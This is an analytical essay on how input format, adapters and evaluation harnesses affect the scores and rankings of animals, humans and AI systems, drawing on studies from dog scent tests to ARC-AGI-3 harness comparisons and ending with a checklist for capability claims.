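This inequality rearranges *b₂ > a₂* so that the left side is how much more A loses than B, and the right side is A's original lead. A format that greatly lowers both agents' scores doesn't change their order if the drops are about the same size, but even a small effect can reverse the order if the agents were close and only one agent's score drops. Researchers need all four scores to observe a change of order directly, and most of the experiments below lack at least one.

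### Mirrors and smells

In the mirror test, an experimenter marks an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror. If the animal uses the mirror to find and touch the mark, many researchers conclude that it recognizes itself. Dogs have not passed this test, but they rely heavily on smell, and a mirror gives them nothing to smell.

Horowitz (2017), in *Smelling themselves*, therefore designed an "olfactory mirror". She let dogs investigate canisters with different odours and measured how long they spent on each. According to the Star-Advertiser's *Study finds dogs recognize themselves based on smell, not sight*, 36 pet dogs took part. The canisters contained a dog's own urine, an unfamiliar dog's urine, or the dog's own urine with another scent added. Some control tests used the added scent alone. The dogs were least interested in their own urine, more interested in the other dog's, and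 most interested in their own with the added scent. Horowitz concludes that dogs recognize their own scent and find it interesting mainly when it has changed.

The added scent corresponds to the mark in the mirror test, but Horowitz told the newspaper that the tests are not precisely parallel, because an animal can use a mirror to correct its appearance and a dog in the odour test has no equivalent. A dog could also behave this way because the odour is familiar, without connecting it to itself. Someone who comes home to a strange smell in the kitchen will investigate without thinking the kitchen is part of her. Gordon Gallup, who devised the mirror test, published a critique with James Anderson in 2018. vglobale.it's *How neglecting original scientific research and claiming for (re)discovering brings us back*, which generally agrees with them, says they discussed what data would definitively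 show that dogs recognise themselves.

The experiment is some evidence that dogs' scores depend on the format, although the smell test may measure a different ability from the mirror test. It can't show whether the format changes how species rank, because all the subjects were dogs. Chimpanzees can pass the mirror test and might do worse than dogs on the smell test, but we would need results for both species on both tests to know.

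Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, took the worry about format much further. He defended the null hypothesis that nonhuman vertebrate species do not differ in intelligence, an assumption to keep until evidence refutes it. He thought that humans differ from the rest only in having a special capacity for language. When one species did worse than another on a test, he attributed the difference to "contextual variables", such as how well the animals perceived the stimuli and how much they wanted the reward. For example, a fish might do worse than a rat because it has trouble seeing the shapes or is less hungry.

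Most researchers who replied in the same journal disagreed with the hypothesis, which Goldman-Rakic and Preuss described as an epitaph for comparative cognition. Delius, in *Clever pigeons and another hypothesis*, was more sympathetic. He and his colleagues had found that pigeons can learn to apply the concepts of identity (picking the item that matches a sample) and oddity (picking the one that differs) under favourable conditions. If an animal can do something only under favourable conditions, its failure under other conditions is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

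Failures can hardly refute Macphail's hypothesis, because if a species fails in ten formats, a defender can always propose an eleventh. A success is more informative, but only if the animal succeeded in the intended way. Another commentator described animals that did well on oddity problems because they quickly learned which item earned a reward in each block of five trials. They had learned how to learn, but showed no sign of having the concept of oddity. The same commentator accepted that the data had not yet refuted Macphail, and argued that researchers could reject his hypothesis only if they published such failures.

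If Macphail was right, a suitable change of input format should remove or reverse the usual ranking of species. His argument is a reason to look for this effect, but not evidence that it occurs.

### People and Q-learning in the same environments

Another way to deal with format is to define the task mathematically and build a separate interface for each kind of agent. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) used this approach to compare people with Q-learning on a simplified intelligence test in the tradition of the Legg-Hutter formula. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that learns from experience how much reward to expect from each action in each state.

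Each environment had several cells, and actions led from one to another. Two characters called Good and Evil moved around by repeating a fixed sequence of actions, and left positive and negative rewards in the cells they visited. The player could see everything but did not know in advance which character was which. A player who moved at random would earn 0 on average. No action could trap the player in a permanently good or bad situation, which ruled out the "hell" that Leike and Hutter used against AIXI.

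Each test had seven environments, each with 3 to 9 cells and 20 to 80 steps. Twenty students and staff from a university department took one test each, and Q-learning took the same 20 tests. The people saw coloured squares with abstract symbols for the two characters, while Q-learning received a description of what each cell contained. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues avoided symbols with an obvious meaning, such as a skull and crossbones for Evil, because these would have favoured the people.

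On a scale from −1 to 1, the people earned an average of 0.237 and Q-learning earned 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two may still differ, because the test statistic in the paper implies a 95% confidence interval from a lead of about 0.05 for people to a lead of about 0.09 for Q-learning. Both earned less in more complex environments, although the correlation was weaker for people (−0.26) than for Q-learning (−0.44).

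Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not conclude from this that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. They don't consider it very intelligent, and they suspect that their test isn't general enough. They had also chosen Q-learning's settings after trying 400 combinations on environments of this kind. But they mainly blame the choice of environments. A test that gives simple environments the most weight gives players little chance to build on earlier knowledge or interact with others, which people are good at.

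Since each agent used only one interface, the experiment can't show whether a different interface would change the scores or the order. It does suggest that the order could easily change. If Evil were marked with a skull, a person would know at once to avoid that character, but Q-learning would treat the skull like any other symbol. Q-learning leads by only 0.022, so even a small improvement in people's scores could put them ahead.

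### A redrawn video game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on familiar pictures. In their game, the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The researchers didn't tell players the goal. They redrew the game in several ways but kept its structure, reward and shortest route to the door. Each version had 120 players, and nobody played more than one. The table gives the averages for the main versions.

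| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As in the third version, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All information about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

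In the version with misleading pictures, the spikes and the creature look like ice cream and coins. This version was harder than the one with plain blocks, so wrong expectations were worse than none. The plain blocks also made the goal harder to guess. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 players did when both were blocks. Many players gave up on the last version, so its average may understate how hard it was.

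No available learning algorithm could solve this game, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller game to compare people with a reinforcement learner. Forty people finished the original version in about 3,000 actions, and another forty finished a redrawn version in about 6,500. The learner, which used curiosity to guide its exploration, needed about 4 million actions for each version.

The pictures therefore affected people's scores but not the learner's. Redrawing the game narrowed the gap, but people still used about 600 times fewer actions than the learner, compared with about 1,300 times fewer in the original, so their advantage doesn't come only from the game suiting them, as is sometimes concluded. The result doesn't show how the two would compare with all the cues hidden. People took eleven times as long in that version of the large game, and the learner never played it.

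The learner also relied on things of the same kind looking alike. Dubey and colleagues tested it on further versions of the small game and found that hiding the objects' identities or the platforms made no significant difference to its performance. When things of the same kind looked different, it needed nearly twice as many actions on average, counting only the runs in which it finished the game. They attribute this to its convolutional neural network, which responds to similar patterns in similar ways wherever they appear in an image.

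In one last game, familiar pictures misled people. The game showed a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen. Thirty people assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. This result comes from a single format, so it doesn't show that changing the format changes the ranking. It would show that only if people outscored the random agent when the princess was a plain block, which might happen if they explored more.

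### Puzzles as text and as images

Language models that accept both text and images allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can give the same model the same puzzle in either form. Many of these experiments use puzzles made of small coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, then has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Researchers usually show people the coloured grids but give models a matrix of numbers, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour.

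In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), Mitchell and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 that received images did substantially worse than the text version on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that each focus on a simple concept, such as inside and outside. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave all 480 ConceptARC puzzles to three stronger models. They asked each model to state the rule in words and to produce the new grid, which counted as correct only if every cell was right. The table gives the percentage of correct grids when the models had a medium reasoning budget. In two of the conditions, the models could also write and run Python programs.

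| Solver | Text | Images | Text, with Python | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 77.1 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 66.0 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 60.2 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 6.9 |
| People | – | 73 | – | – |

The models' scores changed greatly with the input format. Beger and colleagues did not test newer models, so these results may not apply to current ones.

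Whether o3 or people score higher probably also depends on the format. With text, o3 scored about four points higher than people did with images, but with images it scored far lower. There is no score for people given the text version. If they did no better with matrices of numbers than with coloured grids, which seems a safe guess, o3 would lead in text and people would lead in images. The order in text is less clear when o3 has a low reasoning budget, because it scored 68.3% and people might well do better than that.

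We have all four scores for Gemini and Claude. Without Python, Gemini solved about 28 more puzzles than Claude in text, and Claude solved about 5 more than Gemini in images. The measured ranking reverses, but each model tried each puzzle only once, so a difference of five puzzles out of 480 could easily be chance.

A correct grid also doesn't guarantee that the solver understood the puzzle. One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini, working from text, proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by the number that stands for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits the examples but gives the wrong answer for the new grid. A person looking at the picture probably wouldn't think of it, because colours have no obvious numerical order. The matrix keeps the distinctions between colours but adds an order that the puzzle's designers never intended, which makes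 some wrong rules easier to find.

Beger and colleagues classified the rules by hand, and pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of the cases they both judged. When o3 received text input and could use Python, about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept. For people, the figure was about 7%, although another 19% of their rules were missing or too unclear to classify.

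The order of o3 and people depends on what we count as success as well as on the format. If we count only correct grids with the intended rule, o3 gets at most about 55% in text. People get between about 54% and 68% in images, depending on how many of the unclassified rules were right. On this stricter count, o3 no longer has a clear lead in text, so the order may not change with the format.

When the puzzles were images, the models found the intended rule more often than their grids suggested. With Python, o3 stated the rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. Gemini stated the rule for 23.5% and solved 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid. They also had to answer with matrices of numbers, so the image version required them to translate between formats. The text version did not require this, and neither did the human version, in which people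 could draw their answers in an editor.

Gemini also leads Claude on images, by 23.5% to 14.4%, when the score counts rules instead of grids. The apparent change in their order is therefore limited to how well they produce the finished grid.

### Changing how an agent keeps its history

The games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, have no instructions, so players have to find out what to do by trying things. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a model's score for a level is the human number of actions divided by the model's, with the result squared and capped at 1. A model that takes 100 actions where the human benchmark is 10 scores 1% for the level.

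A language model plays a game through a harness, which is software that sends the game's state to the model and the model's actions back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, compares two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. OpenAI designed these features for its own models. The table gives Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort.

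| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores with the two harnesses are 62.7% and 99.9%. Unlike the experiments with redrawn games and picture puzzles, this one changes how the model's history is kept and leaves the way a scene is shown the same. In terms of the loop that Sakcak and colleagues use for robots, the update rule for the internal state changes while the sensor mapping stays the same.

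For example, a player might press a switch that opens a door in a part of the map it can no longer see. If its notes don't mention the switch, it can't tell whether the door is open. It may be able to go back and look, but some facts can't be checked later. *When the harness decides success* (2026) separates information that an agent can look up again from information that it can't. A model may also lose conclusions it had already reached and have to work them out again. This would help explain why Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on the games it solved with both harnesses.

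These results clearly show that the score changed, but it is harder to say whether the models' ranking did. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with ARC Prize's harness, while ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for Anthropic's model of that name. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI tested Sol with its own harness, which retained the model's reasoning and condensed older context. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Sol's score rose to 38.3%, which would put it ahead of Opus 5.

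But only Sol was tested with a new harness, so this comparison lacks one of the four scores. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia, which would put it back in the lead. The increase from 7.8% to 38.3% is almost fivefold, but OpenAI claims a threefold increase in its title, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games. OpenAI also changed two settings at once and, as *When the harness decides success* points out, reported only their combined effect.

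TNW admits that its coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. If we treat OpenAI's harness for Sol as roughly equivalent to the Provider Adapter, the matching scores are 99.9% for Astra and 38.3% for Sol. Astra leads in both comparisons, though the scores change with the harness.

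If we treat each effort level as a separate agent, Astra's table contains some complete sets of four scores, with two agents each tested with both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. Max effort scores 7.9 points higher than high effort with the Standard harness and 1.3 points lower with the Provider Adapter. The setting with no reasoning scores 17.7 points higher than low effort with the Standard harness and 1.3 points lower with the Provider Adapter. The order changes in both pairs, but the reversed gaps are only 1.3 points, and TNW reports OpenAI's estimate that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise.

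ARC Prize also compared Astra with people and found that, with the Provider Adapter and max effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. People remember what they were thinking from one move to the next, so in this respect the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test. To match the Standard harness, people would have to forget everything except their notes, and they would probably need more actions too. The human scores come from ordinary play, so we don't know how people would compare with Astra under that restriction.

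A harness can also contain knowledge about the task. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score shows that the model could take in the game and send back its actions without difficulty. It lacked a suitable strategy for the second game, whereas the harness had supplied one for the first. Because such a harness changes what the agent knows how to do, results like this are poor evidence about format or memory. Every comparison of this kind also depends on whether the harness counts as part of the agent.

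Newer models have since scored at or near the top of the scale. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%, all from October and November 2026. The table has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says results may come from either harness. These four models are within 3 points of each other, while Astra's best scores with the two harnesses are 37 points apart, so ranking the models requires knowing which harness each of them used.

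## What a comparison between differently built agents must fix

A tester who suspects an agent is failing because of the format can use an adapter, a fixed translation between the test and the agent. Suppose an agent in the four-state world groups the states by second digit and always answers with that digit. When the task is to name the first digit, it is right only half the time. If an adapter swaps the two digits before they reach the agent, state 10 arrives as 01 and the agent answers 1, which is correct. With the adapter, it names the first digit correctly in all four states.

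Another adapter keeps the first digit and replaces the second with a 1 if the two digits differ and a 0 if they match. States 01 and 10 arrive as 01 and 11, and states 00 and 11 arrive as 00 and 10. The agent now correctly reports whether the original digits differ by repeating the second digit it receives, whereas before it could only guess.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, suggest that a fair interface should neither add information about the task nor hide any. Both adapters meet this condition, because each turns the four states into four different inputs, from which anyone could work out the original digits. The condition therefore can't show that the swap revealed an ability while the second adapter supplied one. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo add that such a one-to-one mapping can itself take computation, so a fair interface needs further limits.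 The second adapter is a small example, because it compares the digits for the agent.

The swap also helps the agent by moving the correct digit to where the agent looks. Whether this matters depends on what the test is meant to measure. If the test is about naming digits, the agent still has to name the digit after the swap. If it is about comparing digits, the second adapter leaves the agent nothing to compare. If it is about whether the agent can attend to the left-hand side, the swap removes the need for that ability.

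A stricter tester could require one adapter for all tasks. The agent scores 1/2, 1 and 1/2 on the three tasks without an adapter, 1, 1/2 and 1/2 with the swap, and 1/2, 1/2 and 1 with the other adapter. The average is 2/3 in each case. As long as the agent can adjust its answers, no adapter that keeps the four states distinct can change this average, because the adapter only determines which of the three questions the agent can answer. The agent seems able to do all three tasks only if the tester picks a new adapter for each one.

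Adapters can also work on the agent's replies. In the model of Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues, a decision code assigns an answer to each category, and a separate action code turns that answer into the final action. An agent that answers wrongly in every state already makes the distinction the task requires, so swapping its answers would raise its score from 0 to 1.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe people for whom this kind of translation mattered greatly. Others assumed that Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome, was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. Scott Routley also seemed to be in a vegetative state until brain scans showed that he could hear questions and answer yes or no through mental imagery. A helper had to turn Allatt's blinks into letters, and so acted as an adapter that revealed her ability. If the helper had started guessing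 whole words from their first letters, it would have been harder to tell whose words they were.

### Where the agent ends

We can count an adapter as part of the test or as part of the agent, and this choice decides which of them we credit. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that the problem affects every claim about the intelligence of software. He writes *f₁* for a program, *f₂* for whatever interprets it and *f₃* for the surroundings, so the result in the world is *f₃(f₂(f₁))*. The same program can behave differently under another interpreter, so a claim about *f₁* alone is incomplete. He gives Leike and Hutter's results about AIXI as an example. He calls the mistake "computational dualism" after Descartes, who thought the mind was a separate substance acting on the body through the pineal gland.

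His alternative treats the agent as part of the environment and describes only inputs and outputs:

- The environment is a set of states. A fact is the set of states in which it is true, so "the first digit is 0" is the set containing 00 and 01.
- A vocabulary is a list of facts, such as all the facts about one particular computer. A statement combines facts from the vocabulary that can be true together.
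- A task gives some incomplete statements as inputs and specifies which ways of completing them are correct.
- A policy is a statement that restricts how the agent completes its inputs. The more statements contain it, the "weaker" it is.

Bennett argues that a learner should choose the weakest policy that fits its examples, meaning the one contained in the most statements. Suppose the vocabulary describes two binary digits with four facts, one for each value of each digit. The learner has seen one example, with the input "the second digit is 0" and the correct output "both digits are 0". Two policies fit this example. "Both digits are 0" is contained only in itself, while "the first digit is 0" is weaker because it is contained in three statements, in which the second digit is 0, 1 or unspecified. If the next input is "the second digit is 1" and the first digit should again be 0, only the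 weaker policy gives the correct output.

Bennett claims that this allows objective comparison because weakness, unlike program length, depends on what a policy does and not on how it is written down. He cites earlier proofs that the weakest policy is the most likely to work on new tasks. From these he derives an upper limit on intelligence, which an agent reaches by using the vocabulary that leaves the most room for weak policies and then choosing the weakest correct one.

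The claim of objectivity depends on the choice of vocabulary and the list of states. The result about weakness holds for a fixed vocabulary, but two agents with different bodies have different vocabularies. A vocabulary containing every possible fact would remove the need to choose, but Bennett acknowledges that we can build only systems with finite vocabularies, so this isn't possible in practice. Weakness also depends on how the states are listed. With the full vocabulary, a fact is weaker the more states it covers, so "the digits differ", which covers two states, is weaker than "both digits are 0", which covers one. If 00 turned out to be three states, "both digits are 0" would cover three and become the weaker fact. Bennett assumes that the states are irreducible and could reply that a correct list leaves nothing to split, but then only someone who knows the correct list can make the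 objective comparison.

The proofs also assume that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett argues that any other assumption would mean that the environment prefers some goals. But weighting tasks equally is still a choice, and an agent that meets some tasks more often than others has no reason to accept it. Even a sound upper limit wouldn't tell us which of two agents below it is more intelligent. Bennett's criticism of other people's claims is stronger than his replacement for them, and that criticism gives testers a good reason to specify what runs the software.

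In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks and argue that an agent alone does not have it. They illustrate this with three people who have Alzheimer's disease. Otto reaches a museum in Manhattan slowly, with the help of the regular street grid. Notto keeps directions in a notebook and gets there much faster. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and can only wander. Since the differences between them come from the notebook and the surroundings, Barack and Jaegle attribute intelligence to "agents-in-contexts".

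Barack and Jaegle need a way to keep the context from including everything. Navigation requires oxygen, but so do tennis and mathematics, so they exclude whatever all types of task require. This gives a sensible result for some adapters. A text-to-speech converter that an agent uses for every task would be outside the system, and an adapter that compares digits for one task would be inside it. But the rule would also exclude Notto's notebook if he used it for everything he did, which is odd, since he would then depend on it more than ever. Barack and Jaegle say that their conditions cover a range of central cases and do not claim to settle every case.

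Barack and Jaegle attribute intelligence to an agent in a context, which makes comparisons very specific. If any change of context gives a new owner of the intelligence, we can't even compare Otto in the morning with Otto in the evening. They reply that some features of a situation are like an equation's variables, which can change while the equation stays the same, and others are like its parameters. But they don't say which features are which, so a tester who has switched from text to images can't tell from their account whether the same agent-in-context is still taking the test.

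Barack and Jaegle also conclude that intelligence is incommensurable. One of their examples compares Fred, a master toolmaker of the Stone Age, with George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George produces far better tools, but only with his machines. Fred would do badly on a modern aptitude test, as would George on a test of the skills Fred needed. Barack and Jaegle deny that any single ranking covers all agents, contexts and tasks, and infer that artificial general intelligence in the strict sense is impossible. But they accept comparisons of agents-in-contexts on one task, or on several tasks with weights we impose. Their argument therefore rules out rankings that ignore context, though we can still test two agents in the same contexts and report all the scores.

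In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) instead sets perceptual differences aside. Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions. Chen compares people with "AI agents", systems whose perception and movement are comparable to a person's, and so assumes that their inputs and outputs don't limit their intelligence. A fair test then gives every subject the same input conditions. For example, a person and a laundry robot could each decide when to hang out the washing in the same simulated world, and the tester would check how wet the clothes were at the end.

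This is a reasonable idealisation, because if two agents perceived the world alike, perception could not explain a difference in their scores. But a system that accepts images may not perceive them as a person does. OpenAI's o3 accepted images and still solved far fewer puzzles from them than from text. The laundry test has the same problem. A simulation that shows a picture of the sky may favour a person who has watched clouds all her life, while one that shows a table of humidity readings may favour a robot that normally uses a humidity sensor. The two versions might therefore rank the person and the robot differently, even though each version gives both of them the same input.

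The mirror test also gives every animal the same input, which is why researchers doubted that it was fair to dogs. Chen hopes to extend the definition to animals, which would require dropping the assumption of human-like perception.

### Dominance and declared weights

The interface matters on all of these accounts, but a tester can still compare agents by specifying the interface and the tasks. The most cautious comparison is dominance, the one behind Pareto optimality, in which one agent ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every listed task. This doesn't require weighting the tasks. To guard against effects of format, a tester can list the text and image versions of a puzzle as separate tasks, so that an agent must do at least as well on both to rank higher.

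Stating a list of tasks lets us rank more pairs of groupings than the Blackwell order, which covers every task. In the four-state world, the Blackwell order ranks 45 of the 105 pairs. Dominance on the three tasks, judged by best attainable scores, ranks 57. Another 9 pairs tie, and the remaining 39 stay unranked because each grouping scores higher than the other on at least one of the tasks.

The choice of tasks can make a comparison misleading. The grouping that puts 10 with 11 and separates the other two states scores 1, 3/4 and 3/4 on the three tasks, so it dominates the grouping that sets 11 apart, which scores 3/4 on each. If we add the question "is it 11?", the second grouping is always right and the first is right only three times in four, so neither dominates. Someone who left this question out, deliberately or not, would report a clear winner. Adding more tasks doesn't fully solve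 the problem, because no policy dominates any other once the list includes every computable environment.

Declaring a weight for each task gives a complete ranking of the agents by total score. The ranking depends on the weights, and the total can hide large differences on individual tasks. Barack and Jaegle note that with two equally weighted tasks, an agent that scores 1 and 0 ties with one that scores 1/2 on both. They also discuss the contrast between a "Resilient Expert", which does reasonably well under many conditions, and a "Fragile Genius", which does brilliantly under very few.

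Suppose the expert scores 0.5 on each of ten tasks, and the genius scores 1 on one task and 0.2 on the other nine. With equal weights, the expert averages 0.5 and the genius 0.28. If the genius's best task has weight *w*, its average is *w + 0.2(1 − w)*, which exceeds 0.5 only when *w* is more than 0.375. If a tester reports this threshold and not just the ranking, someone who cares almost entirely about that one task can see that the genius is the better choice for them, even though the expert is better for most people.

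### Best scores over a class of adapters

Declared weights still leave an agent at the mercy of the declared interface. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe a universal test as one task with any number of possible interfaces, and suggest defining more universal tests by taking the maximum over less universal ones. If *A* is a class of adapters and *S(π, φ)* is the score of agent *π* with adapter *φ*, the agent's best score is

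*S\*(π) = max, over φ in A, of S(π, φ)*

This gives credit to an agent that needs an unusual format, but the score depends on the class. The table shows the best scores that the agent that registers only the second digit can get when the tester can choose an adapter separately for each task.

| Adapters in the class | First digit | Second digit | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
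| Swap the digits | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Swap, or write in whether they differ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In all three rows, the tester can also leave the input as it is. In the last row, the agent does as well as one that registers both digits and compares them itself. If the class contained every possible adapter, any device with two different responses, such as a thermostat, could answer every yes-or-no question correctly, because an adapter could work out the answer and trigger the right response. The method is informative only if the class is limited, for example to adapters that someone fixes before seeing the tasks, or that do very little computation.

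A useful check is to run the same adapter with an agent that does almost nothing. If an agent that only repeats the second digit also succeeds at the comparison task, the adapter must be doing the comparing. If the adapter only reads the digits aloud, for an agent that can compare them only when it hears them, an agent that repeats the second digit would be right half the time. Any success above that comes from the agent that can compare digits.

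Searching for the best adapter can also inflate scores by chance, as searching for the best-matching layers did with neural networks. An agent that guesses the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions gets 50 right on average, but the best of 20 independent attempts averages about 59. To avoid this, a tester can choose the adapter using one set of questions and measure the score on another. The result is still a lower bound, because an untried adapter may work better.

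### Profiles of abilities

A tester can also keep the scores separate. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo proposes describing AI systems by 14 abilities, grouped so that a system may have one without another. His *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* presents the same idea as a move from measuring tasks to measuring abilities. A profile reports a level for each ability, so it distinguishes the fragile genius from the resilient expert even when their total scores match.

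A profile fixes the list of abilities and how to measure each one, but it does not rank two agents unless one is at least as good in every ability. The profile also depends on how the tester describes the tasks. Suppose a profile of the four-state world lists two abilities, "reading" (naming either digit) and "comparing" (saying whether the digits differ). The agent that registers the second digit reads one digit perfectly and compares no better than chance. Another tester might keep the first digit but replace the second with one that records whether the original two differ. The original second digit shows whether the new digits differ, so the same agent now compares perfectly but can read neither digit.

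Barack and Jaegle raise a related difficulty about counting tasks. Two theorists can describe the same task differently and so disagree about whether two performances use the same capacity. In practice, people agree about many descriptions, which makes profiles workable, but they may agree because humans share habits of representation.

The heading over a score can also suggest more than the test measured. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo mention a small program from 2003 that scored relatively well on many IQ tests. Psychologists treat a high IQ score as a sign of broader ability because the two tend to go together in people, but there was no reason to expect the same of the program. A tester needs evidence that a test indicates reasoning in a given kind of agent before she puts that agent's score under the heading "reasoning".

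### Performance and competence

Better interfaces are worth looking for because an agent can have an ability and still score poorly on a test of it. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction.

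Psychologists already adjust their tests to what infants and animals can physically do. Babies drop their toys as if they don't expect them to fall, but this could be due to poor motor control. When researchers instead track where babies look, the babies stare longer at objects that float without support, as if surprised. Some failures remain after such adjustments. A chimpanzee might fail to learn English only because it has the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with human families and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

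Firestone draws three proposals from experiments on image recognition:

- Limit machines like humans. Tiny changes to a picture can make a neural network misclassify it, although people notice nothing. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of the networks. To make these networks call a cat a dog, the changes had to add dog-like features, and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog.
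- Limit humans like machines. Networks confidently label some meaningless patterns as objects such as a crossword puzzle, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on the list, they agreed with the networks more often than chance.
- Align the task with each species. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. The accuracy of networks declined gradually on the same patches, which researchers had selected in experiments on people. Funke and colleagues selected patches for the networks instead, and the networks' accuracy then collapsed too.

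Firestone also gives a case where the difference remained under fair conditions. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network did not do significantly better than chance after a million. People's blurry vision could not explain the gap, since people did better. People and networks chose between the same two labels, and the simple shapes did not favour people in any obvious way. Firestone concludes that these particular networks really lacked the competence.

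*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, disputes the experiments and re-analyses the results on meaningless patterns. The journal's reviewers pointed out that even the new analyses showed agreement significantly above chance. But the size and cause of the agreement also matter. Someone who has to choose between "crossword puzzle" and "bagel" for a pattern of black and white bars can pick the better label without seeing anything like a crossword.

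Aligning the task by showing people and networks different patches also changes what we can compare. We can ask whether the accuracy of both drops sharply at some patch size, but we can no longer say which recognises more from the same patch. That suits Firestone, who wants to know whether two systems work alike, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know which performs the task better.

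Another objection concerns retraining. Many networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. When researchers trained networks on pictures whose texture gave no clue to the object, the networks began to classify by shape. Firestone infers that the original networks could have used shape but didn't need to. However, training changes a network's weights, so the retrained networks were different from the original ones. The experiment shows that such networks can learn to use shape, but not that they already could.

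It is also unclear which limits count as superficial. Firestone treats limited working memory as a performance constraint when a person gets lost in a long sentence. In a test of planning, the same limit might be part of what we want to measure. Deciding whether memory is part of an agent's competence is much like deciding whether Notto's notebook is part of Notto. Firestone acknowledges that theorists still debate the status of the distinction between competence and performance, but defends it as useful.

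Failures can hardly refute a claim of competence, just as they could hardly refute Macphail's hypothesis. Firestone accepts that a still more accommodating test might reverse a conclusion, even the one about Nim. He answers that each adjustment that fails to help leaves fewer other explanations for the failure, which seems right if the adjustments cover the likely ones. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against the opposite mistake, "anthropofabulation", which means scoring other agents against an inflated idea of human competence. A tester who makes allowances for a machine's mistakes should also measure how often people make the same ones.

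### What a capability claim should state

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that rigorous comparisons of people and learning algorithms on the same task help to support accurate claims about success rates. For agents with different representations, "the same task" needs spelling out. A claim about capability should state:

- the tasks, including what counts as success, since an agent can produce a correct answer by a rule that misses the point;
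- the weight of each task, with the separate scores, so that readers can apply other weights;
- the input format, and the form in which the agent has to reply;
- the adapter, including anything that stores or condenses the agent's history, how many alternatives the tester tried, whether it changes from task to task, and how well a trivial agent does with it;
- the resources, such as time, computing power, memory, tools, number of attempts and earlier training on similar tasks.

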